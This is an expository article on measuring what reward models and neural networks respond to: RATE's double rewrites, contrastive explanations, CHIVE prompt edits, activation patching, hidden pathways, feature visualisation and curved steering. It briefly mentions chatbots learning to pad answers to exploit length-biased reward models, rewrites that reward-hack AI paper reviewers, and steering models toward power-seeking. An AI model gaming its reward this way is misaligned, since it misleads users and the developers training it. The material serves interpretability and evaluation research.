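Edits to text have side effects, just as edits to pictures do. This matters for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers to prompts so that developers can train it to give answers that score higher. Developers usually train the reward model on pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. The model predicts that the first answer is better with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two answers' scores, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

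People may have preferred the longer answers in those pairs because they contained more information. If the reward model learned to reward length itself, the chatbot will learn to pad its answers. The same can happen with cheerfulness or a formal tone.

### Comparing long answers with short ones

Comparing the average scores of long and short answers can suggest that length affects a reward model's score when it doesn't. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) calls the difference between these averages the naive estimate. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to helpful answers and 0 to all others, whatever their length. If 80 per cent of the long answers and 30 per cent of the short ones are helpful, the naive estimate is 0.5, although length has no effect on the score.

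Reber and colleagues want to estimate the average treatment effect instead, which is the Causal Concept Effect applied to answers rather than pictures. It compares the scores of two versions of an answer that differ only in length. Only one version exists, so someone has to write the other.

GPT-4o was told to make each answer longer, shorter, more positive or more negative and change nothing else, but it made other changes too. When it shortened film reviews, it also removed stray formatting code. It corrected typing errors and made casual answers more formal. In one sample, the original answer apologised for not understanding the term "task rabbit" and asked what it meant. The "more positive" version began "Certainly!" and explained the term. The score rose from 0.077 to 0.108, but the rewrite had added an explanation as well as a more positive tone.

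### A rewrite of a rewrite

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) never uses the score of the original answer. If the original $y$ is short, GPT-4o lengthens it to give $y'$, then shortens $y'$ to give $y''$. With $R$ for the reward model and $x$ for the prompt, the estimate is

$$\hat{\tau} = R(x, y') - R(x, y'') .$$

If the original is long, GPT-4o shortens it first and then lengthens the result. Either way, the method subtracts the short rewrite's score from the long rewrite's score. GPT-4o wrote both, so both should have its grammar and tone. In the "task rabbit" sample, the second rewrite kept the explanation and scored 0.094, so the estimated effect of positive sentiment fell from 0.031 to 0.014.

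Reber and colleagues prove that the average of these differences is correct under two assumptions. They divide an answer into the target attribute $W$, features $Z$ that rewriting leaves alone (such as the topic) and features $\xi$ that it may change (such as grammar). The first assumption is that the score is a sum,

$$R = R_{W,Z} + R_{\xi} ,$$

so the value of good grammar does not depend on length. The second is that every rewrite draws $\xi$ afresh from the same distribution, whatever text it starts from and whichever way it changes $W$. The average of $R_\xi$ is then the same for $y'$ and $y''$ and cancels, which leaves only the effect of $W$.

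### When the side effects cancel

Suppose the true effect of length on the reward is 1.0, and a short, untidy answer scores 0. The first rewrite lengthens the answer and cleans up its grammar, and the cleaner grammar adds another 0.4. Comparing this rewrite with the original therefore gives an estimated length effect of 1.4. RATE's estimate depends on what the second rewrite does to the grammar.

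| Effect of the second rewrite on grammar | Score of $y'$ | Score of $y''$ | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds nothing more | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Adds another 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Undoes the first improvement | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

RATE removes the first rewrite's side effect completely but subtracts whatever the second rewrite adds. It therefore works well when the first rewrite cleans up the text so fully that a second has nothing left to improve. Otherwise, its error can be as large as the simpler comparison's, but in the opposite direction.

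For answers that start long, the error has the opposite sign. If the second rewrite adds another 0.4, RATE gives 1.4 for these answers, compared with 0.6 for answers that start short. With equal numbers of long and short originals, the two errors cancel and the overall estimate is 1.0. A gap between the two groups could therefore be a sign of these errors, but it could also be real, since a reward model may respond differently to adding an attribute than to removing it, as Reber and colleagues point out.

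A third rewrite would be a better check. Lengthening $y''$ gives a second long version, which should score the same on average as the first. If it scores higher, the text is still improving with each rewrite.

Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers with their scores from the reward model ArmoRM, which give some idea of how large these effects are. In the four that started short, the longer rewrite scored on average 0.029 higher than the original, but only 0.004 higher than a second rewrite that shortened it again. One original contained the typo "form heating". GPT-4o corrected it while lengthening the text, and the score rose from 0.079 to 0.095. The shortened rewrite scored 0.104, so the apparent effect of length is negative when the two rewrites are compared. Four samples can't establish an average, but in these most of the apparent reward for length came from something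 else.

### When grammar and length interact

The assumption that scores add up matters as much as the one about rewriting. The four rules from the toy data show why, if A means "long" and B means "clean". The original is short and untidy, $y'$ is long and clean, and $y''$ is short and clean.

| Score is 1 if the answer is | Rewrite minus original | RATE | True effect of length on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
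| long | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| clean | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| long and clean | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| long or clean | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A single rewrite gives the same result for all four rules. RATE correctly separates the first two but is wrong about the other two, because it measures the effect of length on clean answers. Under "long and clean", clean grammar is a supporting feature, since length raises the score only if the grammar is also clean. RATE's result may still be more useful to someone who wants to know how the reward model treats text that a language model has already polished.

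### Planted correlations and real reward models

To test RATE, Reber and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the reward model, because making a film review longer should not make it more positive. They built collections of 9,148 reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short.

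The naive estimate grew with the correlation, as the correlational difference did for the coloured bars, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. In a similar test with ArmoRM, the researchers introduced a correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The naive estimate of helpfulness's effect again grew with the correlation, while RATE's estimate stayed almost constant.

These tests show that rewriting solves the problem of correlations in the collection, but they are weaker evidence that the second rewrite solves the problem of side effects. In the helpfulness test, a single rewrite also gave nearly constant estimates, though they varied more than RATE's. A sentiment classifier is unlikely to respond much to grammar, so the first test provides little evidence about whether grammatical side effects cancel.

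On real reward models, the choice of estimate changed the conclusions. The naive estimate overstated how much a model called FsfairX rewards length. Other researchers had modified FsfairX to remove several biases, including this one. By RATE's estimates, they removed the length bias, but the new model penalised complexity. ArmoRM had little length bias and didn't penalise complexity. Single and double rewrites also gave substantially different estimates for several attributes, which shows that the side effects of rewriting are large enough to matter. Nobody knows the true effects for these models, so these results can't show whether RATE removed all the side effects.

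### Side effects that come and go with the attribute

The hardest case is the last row of the grammar table, where the second rewrite undoes the side effect. If lengthening an answer adds technical terms and shortening it removes them, all the long versions have them and none of the short ones do. RATE's estimate of the effect of length then includes the effect of the technical terms. A third rewrite wouldn't reveal this, because the two long versions would score the same.

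In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE's procedure to make pairs of answers that differ in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. In their example of lengthening, the longer answer about exercise also introduces "muscular fortification" and cortisol levels, so it contains more jargon and more information.

People in their study judged the same pairs, which is a useful safeguard because they should also notice if a longer version is better for some other reason. The reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. They preferred lists 89.5 per cent of the time, but disagreed with people on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. So a strong preference for an edited answer doesn't by itself show a fault in the reward model. Human judgements help identify faults,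 but they don't show which of the changed features the model responded to.

Side effects that every rewrite shares are easier to detect. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), language models scored research papers before and after other models had rewritten them. Among papers with low original ratings, the presentation score rose from 2.65 to 2.84 when the rewrite shifted the presentation of evidence in a "positive" direction, and to 2.90 when the shift was "negative". General polishing could explain both increases. Chance may also explain some of the rise, since papers chosen for their low ratings tend to score higher the next time. Subtracting the "negative" rewrites' score from the "positive" rewrites' score removes both problems and leaves a difference of −0.06.

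*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea inside a reward model. It trains one internal number to represent each attribute, such as length or confidence, and uses a separate term to capture changes common to all the rewrites. This keeps general polishing out of the number for length. But jargon that appears only in lengthened answers isn't common to all the rewrites, so it could still end up in that number.

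Whether such a change is an error depends on the question. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generate CVs and other texts from a causal model and deliberately let a change in one concept alter the concepts that depend on it, as savings followed salary in the loan example. RATE is meant to hold everything else fixed, which is more useful for repairing a reward model than for predicting what a chatbot will learn from it.

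### "Even if the answer had been rude"

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, explain why a reward model prefers one answer to another by rewriting one of the two. A rewrite that flips the preference is a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is a semi-factual. They chose 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, relevance and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words, then makes the preferred answer worse or the other answer better by changing the text around those words.

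This method produced counterfactuals in both directions for 69 and 80 per cent of comparisons on two datasets of short answers, and for 33 per cent on a third dataset with much longer answers. Two other rewriting methods did so for at most 26 per cent of comparisons on any of the three datasets.

Jiang and colleagues then measured how often changing each attribute flipped the preference. Three reward models scored the same rewrites of answers from a dataset about harmful topics. When GPT-4o made the preferred answers worse, two of the models ranked the attributes similarly, with a correlation of 0.68. The third model, the only one trained on that dataset, produced a ranking that had correlations of only 0.16 and 0.10 with theirs. The models must have responded differently to the same texts, but the comparison doesn't show whether they were responding to the named attributes or to side effects.

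General polishing could also distort the flip rates. It strengthens edits meant to improve a rejected answer but counteracts edits meant to make a preferred answer worse. A low flip rate for preferred answers may therefore mean that the attribute has little effect, or that better grammar offset the edit's effect.

In one example, a user asks about betting on dog fights, and the reward model prefers the answer that avoids the question. Making that answer disrespectful raised its score. This meets the definition of a semi-factual ("Even if the answer had been rude, the model would still have preferred it"), but the sentence doesn't show that rudeness helped. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their semi-factuals don't separate such cases. The sentence also leaves out the likely supporting feature, the refusal to discuss dog fights. Rewriting the answer to discuss them was enough to reverse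 the preference. Testing a rude answer that discusses them would show whether the model's preference for the rude version also depends on the refusal.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires an explanation to pass two tests. Adding the named behaviour to the lower-scoring answer must raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer must lower its score. Explanations made with Jiang and colleagues' method passed both tests in only 19 to 23 per cent of cases, depending on the reward model. Explanations from He and colleagues' own explainers, which were trained on feedback from such tests, passed both in 38 to 48 per cent.

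Testing both the addition and the removal of a behaviour catches some side effects. If a behaviour has no effect but every rewrite raises the score by 0.4 through cleaner grammar, the adding test succeeds and the removing test fails. But the removing test would also fail for a behaviour with a true effect of 0.3, because removing it would change the score by −0.3 + 0.4 = +0.1, so some rejected explanations may be right. The tests would miss a side effect that reverses with the edit, such as jargon that increases when a rewrite lengthens the text and decreases when it shortens it.

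### CHIVE: editing the prompt and sampling again

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system developed in a research programme at the AI company Anthropic. CHIVE avoids rewriting answers by editing the prompt and letting the model under study answer again.

The system samples 30 answers to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations. Another language model looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes/no question that detects it. An investigating agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, the agent edits the prompt, collects another 30 answers and uses the same question to count how often the behaviour occurs. A judge then scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

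In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B model had to explain a short program. Its function `randomNum(max, min)` multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma usually treated the first number as the upper limit. The investigating agent changed the names but not what the program does.

| Names of the two numbers | Answers with the wrong range |
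|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| a, min | 17% |
| multiplier, offset | 10% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

Replacing either name removes most of the errors, so each name is a supporting feature for the other. This is close to the rule "A and B". The edit that Karvonen and colleagues highlight replaces both names at once, so it can't show the effect of replacing only one.

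They turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit changes how often a behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by 15 or less. With 30 answers on each side of the comparison, the standard error of a difference can reach 13 points, so a 50-point change is very unlikely to be due to chance. For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 remained after filtering and balancing.

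These claims can be used to test other explanation methods. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It ranked a random true claim above a random false one 81.4 per cent of the time. Giving it one of three tools for reading Gemma's internal activity did not help (80.8 to 81.2 per cent). Training on such claims made two models much better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour. In a separate test, though, models predicted these changes no better than a different model trained on the same claims about them.

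### Would CHIVE notice a side effect?

Two of CHIVE's filters can catch unintended changes. In the first, a language model compares the original and edited prompts without seeing the result and flags edits that change several things. It should flag an edit that was meant to shorten a prompt but also deleted an instruction. In the second, an agent makes the edit again from a short description, and CHIVE keeps the claim only if the result is the same. An effect that came from one unlucky choice of words should disappear in this test. Each filter removes roughly a tenth of the claims.

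Neither filter is designed for a side effect that every version of the edit shares. In another case, Gemma had to introduce a video about an actor who "Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and invented a story about secret charity work. The story disappeared when the agent changed "Crew" to "Fans". The explanation is that Gemma treats a gift to a definite group of people as charity. Only one word changed, so the comparison would show no problem, and repeating the edit would give the same result. But the edit also means that the recipients are no longer the actor's colleagues, which could be why the story disappeared. CHIVE measured the change in behaviour, so the claim that this edit causes it is true even if the explanation is wrong.

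Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat the measured results as facts and the explanations as claims that may be mistaken. In a summary for Anthropic's research blog, they add that it is often difficult to design an edit that isolates the suspected cause. CHIVE's best protection against this problem is that the agent can run more experiments. With `randomNum`, it tried "upper" and "lower", which also suggest limits, and "multiplier" and "offset", which describe the calculation, so the error could not simply come from the words "max" and "min". In the other case, it could change "Crew" to "Hospital", which is a definite recipient but not a group of colleagues. The explanation would be more convincing if the charity story returned.

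## Changing activations inside a network: answers that come through unused pathways

Editing a prompt can show that a model's answer changes, but not which activations (the outputs of the network's units) caused the change. To find out, researchers change activations directly. PIECE altered a network's activations and then searched for a picture to match them. In the experiments below, the researcher overwrites some activations partway through the calculation and lets the later layers finish it.

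Activation patching is the most common way to change activations inside a network. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a simple example. A researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replaces that component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

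Other methods change only part of an activation. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two classes. Steering often uses the same operation to control a model's behaviour. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new coordinates for the activations, so that swapping some of these coordinates between two inputs changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts. In all these methods, the altered activation is a generated example and the later layers are the classifier.

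### Combining parts of two activations

Suppose two units in a network always have the same value, like A and B in the toy data. If a researcher copies the first unit's value from an input with activations (0, 0) into one with (1, 1), the next layer receives (0, 1), which no real input produces.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this problem is very general. In their simplest case, the activations for one class fill a disc of radius $r$. Measured from the centre, one activation is at $(r, 0)$ and another at $(0, r)$, both on the surrounding circle. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

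$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} .$$

The patched activation is therefore about 41 per cent further out than any natural one. This is the worst case, but if the activations are spread evenly around the circle, half of all random swaps land outside it.

Their general theorem is that every swap stays within a set of activations only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. The only convex shapes (those without dents or holes) that meet this condition are boxes aligned with the axes. The theorem covers which combinations can occur but not how often they do, so a swap inside the box can still produce a very rare combination.

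Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods shift the activations of language models. The methods were mean-difference patching, DAS and sparse autoencoders, the last of which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few learned features. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to form another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a matched set of natural activations was. Even the sparse autoencoder, which is meant to reproduce its input, moved the activations. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

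### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural activations a divergence. It is harmless to many claims if the later layers ignore it. Let $\psi$ be the calculation that a claim is about and $X$ a set of natural activations. The changes that $\psi$ ignores form its behavioural null-space:

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x) \ \text{for all } x \in X \,\} .$$

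For example, the later layers may respond only to the sign of one internal number. Replacing it with a larger number of the same sign can create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same.

A divergence can be pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of a given kind but affects the output under the intervention. It can also cause a dormant change, which alters the answer only in contexts the researcher doesn't test.

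Whether a divergence does harm depends on the claim. If two changes cancel before the last layer, they don't affect a claim about the output, but they can invalidate a claim about the layers in between.

### A unit that stays silent on natural inputs

Grant and colleagues' two-layer example shows a hidden pathway in operation. An activation $h$ has four coordinates and feeds three units. Each unit outputs 0 if its sum is negative:

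$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\ u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5),\\ u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4). \end{aligned}$$

The network adds the three outputs to get a score, and predicts class A if the score is above zero and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. Their average is [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] for class A and [0, 0, 1, 0.5] for class B, so the mean difference is [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5]. Adding this difference to the class-B activations is supposed to move them into class A.

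| Activation | Coordinates | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Natural A, case 2 | [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Natural B, case 1 | [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B, case 2 | [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Altered B, case 1 | [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
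| Altered B, case 2 | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

Both answers flip to A, but case 1 flips only because of unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural activations. Case 2 flips through unit 1, which natural class-A inputs also use. Judged by the answers alone, the intervention seems to have worked in both cases. The scores don't distinguish them either, because 0.5 and 0.25 are exactly the scores of the natural class-A activations.

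An extended version of the example shows a dormant change. The network can also answer C, and a number $v$ from the context raises the score for C. After the intervention, the network answers A in case 1 when $v$ is below 0.75 and C when $v$ is above it. With the published weights, no natural activation produces the answer C until $v$ exceeds 1.25. Someone who tested only contexts with $v$ below 0.75 would miss this difference.

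### What the projection check undoes

As a check, Grant and colleagues propose moving the altered activation to the nearest point among the natural class-A activations and their weighted averages. In the example, unit 3 then becomes inactive and the answer is no longer A. They conclude that the original flip came from divergence, not from a mechanism within the natural range.

The following calculation is not in their paper, but it uses their weights and gives a reason to doubt this conclusion. The two natural class-A activations and their weighted averages form the line segment

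$$[t,\; 1-t,\; 1,\; 0], \qquad 0 \le t \le 1 .$$

The nearest point to both altered activations is its midpoint, [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0], which is the average of class A. This point scores 0, so the network outputs B. The check therefore also undoes the flip in case 2, which used a natural unit, so it can't show that a hidden pathway caused either flip.

The projection moves both activations to the midpoint, which happens to be the only point on the segment where the network doesn't answer A. Unit 1 is active when $t$ is above ½ and unit 2 when $t$ is below ½, and the score is positive everywhere except at exactly $t = ½$.

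Switching off unit 3 distinguishes the cases better. In case 1, the score then falls from 0.5 to 0 and the answer returns to B, while in case 2 nothing changes.

Case 2 is still not entirely natural, because the fourth coordinate of the altered activation is 0.5, and in natural class-A activations it is always 0. The 0.5 is left over from the original class-B activation. The first two coordinates bring unit 1 exactly to its threshold, and the 0.5 pushes it past, which makes the 0.5 a supporting feature for the answer A. The experiment supports the claim that unit 1 can produce the answer A, but not that it did so for the usual reason.

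### Dormant directions

Makelov and colleagues had found a similar problem two years earlier. They studied patches that change an activation only along a single direction. For such a patch to work, the activation must differ between the two inputs along that direction, and changes along it must be able to affect the output. They showed that the patched direction can get each of these properties from a different, unrelated direction.

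A small example shows how. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for one prompt and −1 for the other, but the later layers ignore it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 for both prompts, so it is dormant. Neither coordinate explains why the model treats the prompts differently. Now patch the diagonal direction, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, from the first prompt into the second:

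$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1) .$$

The dormant coordinate is now 1 and can change the answer. Replacing the whole activation with that of the first prompt, (1, 0), would leave the dormant coordinate at 0 and have no effect.

In one task, a language model had to choose which of two names completes a sentence. DAS found a direction in one layer that seemed to carry the position of a name. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8 per cent. If the layer supplied the information, replacing all of it should have had the larger effect.

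Another example from Grant and colleagues makes the supporting feature easier to see. A network decides by the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4 ,$$

and $h_1$ always equals $h_2$ on natural inputs, so the two cancel. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives $y = 1$ and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives $y = -1$. Copying only $h_2$ from the second into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and $y = -1$, the answer of the input it came from. A researcher might conclude that $h_2$ carries the decision. But if $h_1$ also rose to 3, as it would on natural inputs, $y$ would return to 1. The flip depends on leaving $h_1$ behind.

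Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice. Makelov and colleagues note that their dormant directions can also be described as cancelling pairs, but they find it implausible that so many layers would contain a real representation of this kind.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can also cover intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. The arithmetic of the dormant direction isn't in doubt, but its importance for existing research depends on how often successful interventions rely on such a direction.

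### Planting pathways to test the detectors

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the wrong reason. So in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built hidden pathways into four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. They set each pathway's threshold just above the highest value any test prompt produced, so the pathways stayed inactive and the models' answers didn't change. They ran about 1.4 million interventions and counted one as a wrong-mechanism success if it succeeded only with the pathways switched on.

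In one task, the models had to choose a verb that agrees with a singular or plural noun, and in the other, they had to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

An activation's distance from the natural ones can be a poor warning sign. It wouldn't help in Grant and colleagues' example, because both altered activations are exactly 0.5 from the class-A segment. In Liu and Chen's tests it was often worse than guessing. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation ranked a wrong-mechanism success above a right-mechanism one only 21 to 46 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of pathway, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations. One possible reason is that the tests included very large shifts in natural directions, which can move an activation a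 long way without a hidden pathway.

The paper's own test is a more general version of switching off unit 3. It reruns the intervention while keeping every later unit within the range it has on natural inputs that give the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. When the planted pathways pushed individual units outside their natural range, the test ranked the two kinds of success correctly 82 to 100 per cent of the time. In the simplest version of the experiment, where the pathways are new units, a correct ranking is almost guaranteed because the test switches off the same units that define the correct answer.

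A harder version spreads the pathway over 128 existing units and keeps each unit within its natural range, so that only the combination is unusual, as with (0, 1) in the toy data. On the three larger models, the basic test's score dropped to between 39 and 70 per cent. Moving the later activations closer to natural combinations before applying the test raised the score to between 73 and 85 per cent in some settings, but it stayed near chance in two others.

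DAS was especially prone to using the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models that contained pathways visible in single units, more than half of the decision margin came from those pathways in 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task. This is unsurprising because the training rewards any direction that produces the desired answer.

They then looked for natural hidden pathways in the unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on later units outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of one group of successes did, but that group came from a version of DAS barred from using the directions known to carry the answer, so the figure isn't a rate for ordinary experiments. These results suggest that such illusions are uncommon in practice, at least in the older models. They don't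 rule out pathways made of unusual combinations, which the test often misses.

### Training interventions to stay close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues' remedy is to penalise divergence when training DAS. For every altered activation $\hat{h}$, they average natural activations that should carry the same information. With $h_{\text{CL}}$ for this average, the penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\text{CL}}) .$$

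The first term penalises distance and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small amount of this penalty reduced divergence without making the interventions less accurate.

They also tested the penalty on a small network that sorts simulated activations into ten classes. Here they applied it only to the coordinates that matter for the answer, and used it instead of the usual training signal. Divergence fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99 per cent.

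To find out whether lower divergence is useful, they trained DAS on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on the new classes tended to be lower when divergence was higher, and divergence accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy. But by their regression, a drop in divergence like the one above, from 0.032 to 0.007, predicts a gain of less than one percentage point. The 30 runs also mixed three training methods, so the choice of method could have affected both divergence and accuracy.

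Grant and colleagues say that smaller divergence reduces the risk from hidden pathways but doesn't remove it. The two-layer example suggests another difficulty, because the network puts the average of its natural class-A activations, [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0], in class B. A penalty that pulls activations towards this average would pull them towards the wrong answer. Averages are safer targets when a class's activations form a single cluster than when the class contains several distinct kinds of case.

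### Pictures made to activate a unit

Another way to study a unit is feature visualisation, which means making a picture that activates the unit as strongly as possible. The software usually starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step. For a unit in the last layer that stands for "cat", the picture is supposed to show which features the network uses to recognise a cat.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes visualisations in the same way as photographs. In every layer of the image classifier Inception-V1, they compared the activations for a class's visualisation with those for natural images of the class. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two natural images of the same class and 0 is that between images of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first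 two thirds of the network, where a "cat" visualisation was about as similar to cat photographs as pictures of aeroplanes or pizza are. It rose only in the last third.

So the picture activates the "cat" unit mostly through a different route. This matters little in the earliest layers, since a synthetic picture can have unusual colours and textures and still show a cat. But the mismatch continued into layers that respond to parts of objects. The result covers only one visualisation method on one fairly old network, and it doesn't show that the pictures are useless.

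Geirhos and colleagues also built an extreme case. They added units to another image classifier, ResNet-50, that stay inactive on natural images but respond to the much stronger activations that visualisations produce. The visualisations of all 512 units in one layer became almost identical, while the network's accuracy didn't change. Liu and Chen's planted pathways work in much the same way.

People can still learn something from such pictures. In an earlier study, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), ten participants saw pictures that strongly or weakly activated part of Inception-V1, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82 per cent of the time after seeing synthetic pictures and 92 per cent after seeing natural ones, where guessing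 would give 50 per cent. They were also faster with natural pictures. In a second experiment with 23 people, some saw only one example picture, and they were right 65 per cent of the time with synthetic pictures and 73 per cent with natural ones.

The study measures how well people predict a unit's response to photographs, and natural pictures help them do this better. It doesn't measure whether people know which feature the unit responds to. If a unit responds to blue sky and most of its top photographs show aeroplanes in the sky, a participant who thinks it detects aeroplanes will usually choose correctly. Natural examples keep correlated features together, so they can't distinguish the four rules in the toy data either. A synthetic picture might show sky without an aeroplane, but the network may process it in an unusual way.

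### Steering along a curve

Plausibility constraints keep a counterfactual search near real inputs, and several groups have recently tried to keep steered activations near natural ones in a similar way. Ordinary steering moves an activation along a straight line. If the natural activations lie on a curve, the line leaves the curve and passes through activations that don't occur naturally.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each answer, they averaged the activations in one late layer over all the questions with that answer. The seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week, and they fitted a smooth curve through them. With $h_0$ and $h_1$ for the averages of the first and last day, $u_0$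 and $u_1$ for their positions along the curve, and $s$ for the curve itself, the two ways to steer are

$$\text{straight: } (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad \text{curved: } s\bigl((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\bigr),$$

where $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Along the curve, the most likely answer moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not next to each other. On some tasks, words unrelated to the question became more likely than any possible answer near the middle of the line.

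They repeated this with months, letters and people's ages. To measure how natural the answers were, they fitted another curve to the model's usual output probabilities and added up the distance from it along each path, with a lower total meaning more natural answers.

| Task | Straight | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

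On average, outputs along the curved paths were about 2.8 times closer to the model's usual outputs. Part of this difference results from the method itself. The curve from Monday to Thursday runs close to the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model is expected to give those answers along the way. Outputs at points between the averages are a better test.

Searching in the other direction gives more independent evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues looked for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order, without requiring the activations to follow the curve. On weekdays, the paths they found matched the curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines. The match was weaker on ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24.

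The method also worked on a grid of arbitrary words that the model had learned from its prompt. Steering could move the answer up or down the grid without changing its column. In a separate network trained to predict video of a car in a valley, curved steering moved the car smoothly up the hill. Straight steering blurred the car or left its position unclear, and then the car jumped to the end.

### Side effects of straight-line steering

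A side effect is easy to measure when the output is a probability distribution. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of random numbers with a mean of 300 or 700 and a standard deviation of 100. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the right mean and spread. They then steered the activations for a mean of 300 towards those for 700. When the predicted mean reached 500, steering in a straight line had made the spread much larger, while steering along the fitted curve had largely preserved it.

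A wide spread can also occur naturally. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the list itself from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the model's predictions also spread out for a while before settling. Straight steering may therefore produce something like the model's ordinary uncertainty after a sudden change, but similar outputs don't prove that the activations are similar. A wide spread is still the wrong result for somebody who wants to change only the mean.

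Evidence about more useful kinds of steering is less direct. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, steered two language models on traits such as power-seeking. Stronger steering increased the models' preference for answers that showed the trait, but reduced their ability to give coherent and relevant answers. They explain this loss by assuming that strong steering pushes activations away from the natural set. Curves based on this assumption fit the data closely, but that doesn't show that distance from natural activations caused the loss.

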